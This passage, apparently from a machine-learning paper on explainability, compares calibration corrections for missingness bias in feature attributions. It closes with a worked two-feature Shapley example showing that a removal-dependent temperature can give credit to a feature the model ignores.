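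Madsen and colleagues say developers should deploy the masked fine-tuned model itself, so that the model they test is the one in use. This works for a new system but doesn't help explain decisions that an older model has already made.

Sridhar and colleagues likewise expect developers to deploy the corrected model, and found that its accuracy on complete inputs stayed about the same. Decker and colleagues point out that ReCalX preserves every predicted class. These are reasonable assurances about the predictions, but attributions depend on how the output changes when features are missing, and both methods alter that.

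A correction that varies with the number of missing features can even give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model has two features and uses only the first. Its log odds are 3 when feature 1 is present and 0 when the baseline replaces it. The probabilities are 0.95 and 0.5, so the Shapley values are 0.45 and 0. Now let the temperature be 1 for complete inputs and 2 when one feature is missing. Keeping only feature 1 gives log odds of 3/2 and a probability of 0.82. The Shapley values become

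φ₁ = ½ (0.82 − 0.5) + ½ (0.95 − 0.5) ≈ 0.39

φ₂ = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (0.95 − 0.82) ≈ 0.07

Feature 2 gets credit because removing it changes the temperature, although feature 2 never affects the original model's output. MCal has the same problem when it uses a separate correction for each level of removal. A single correction for all levels would keep an ignored feature's score at zero but would leave more missingness bias.
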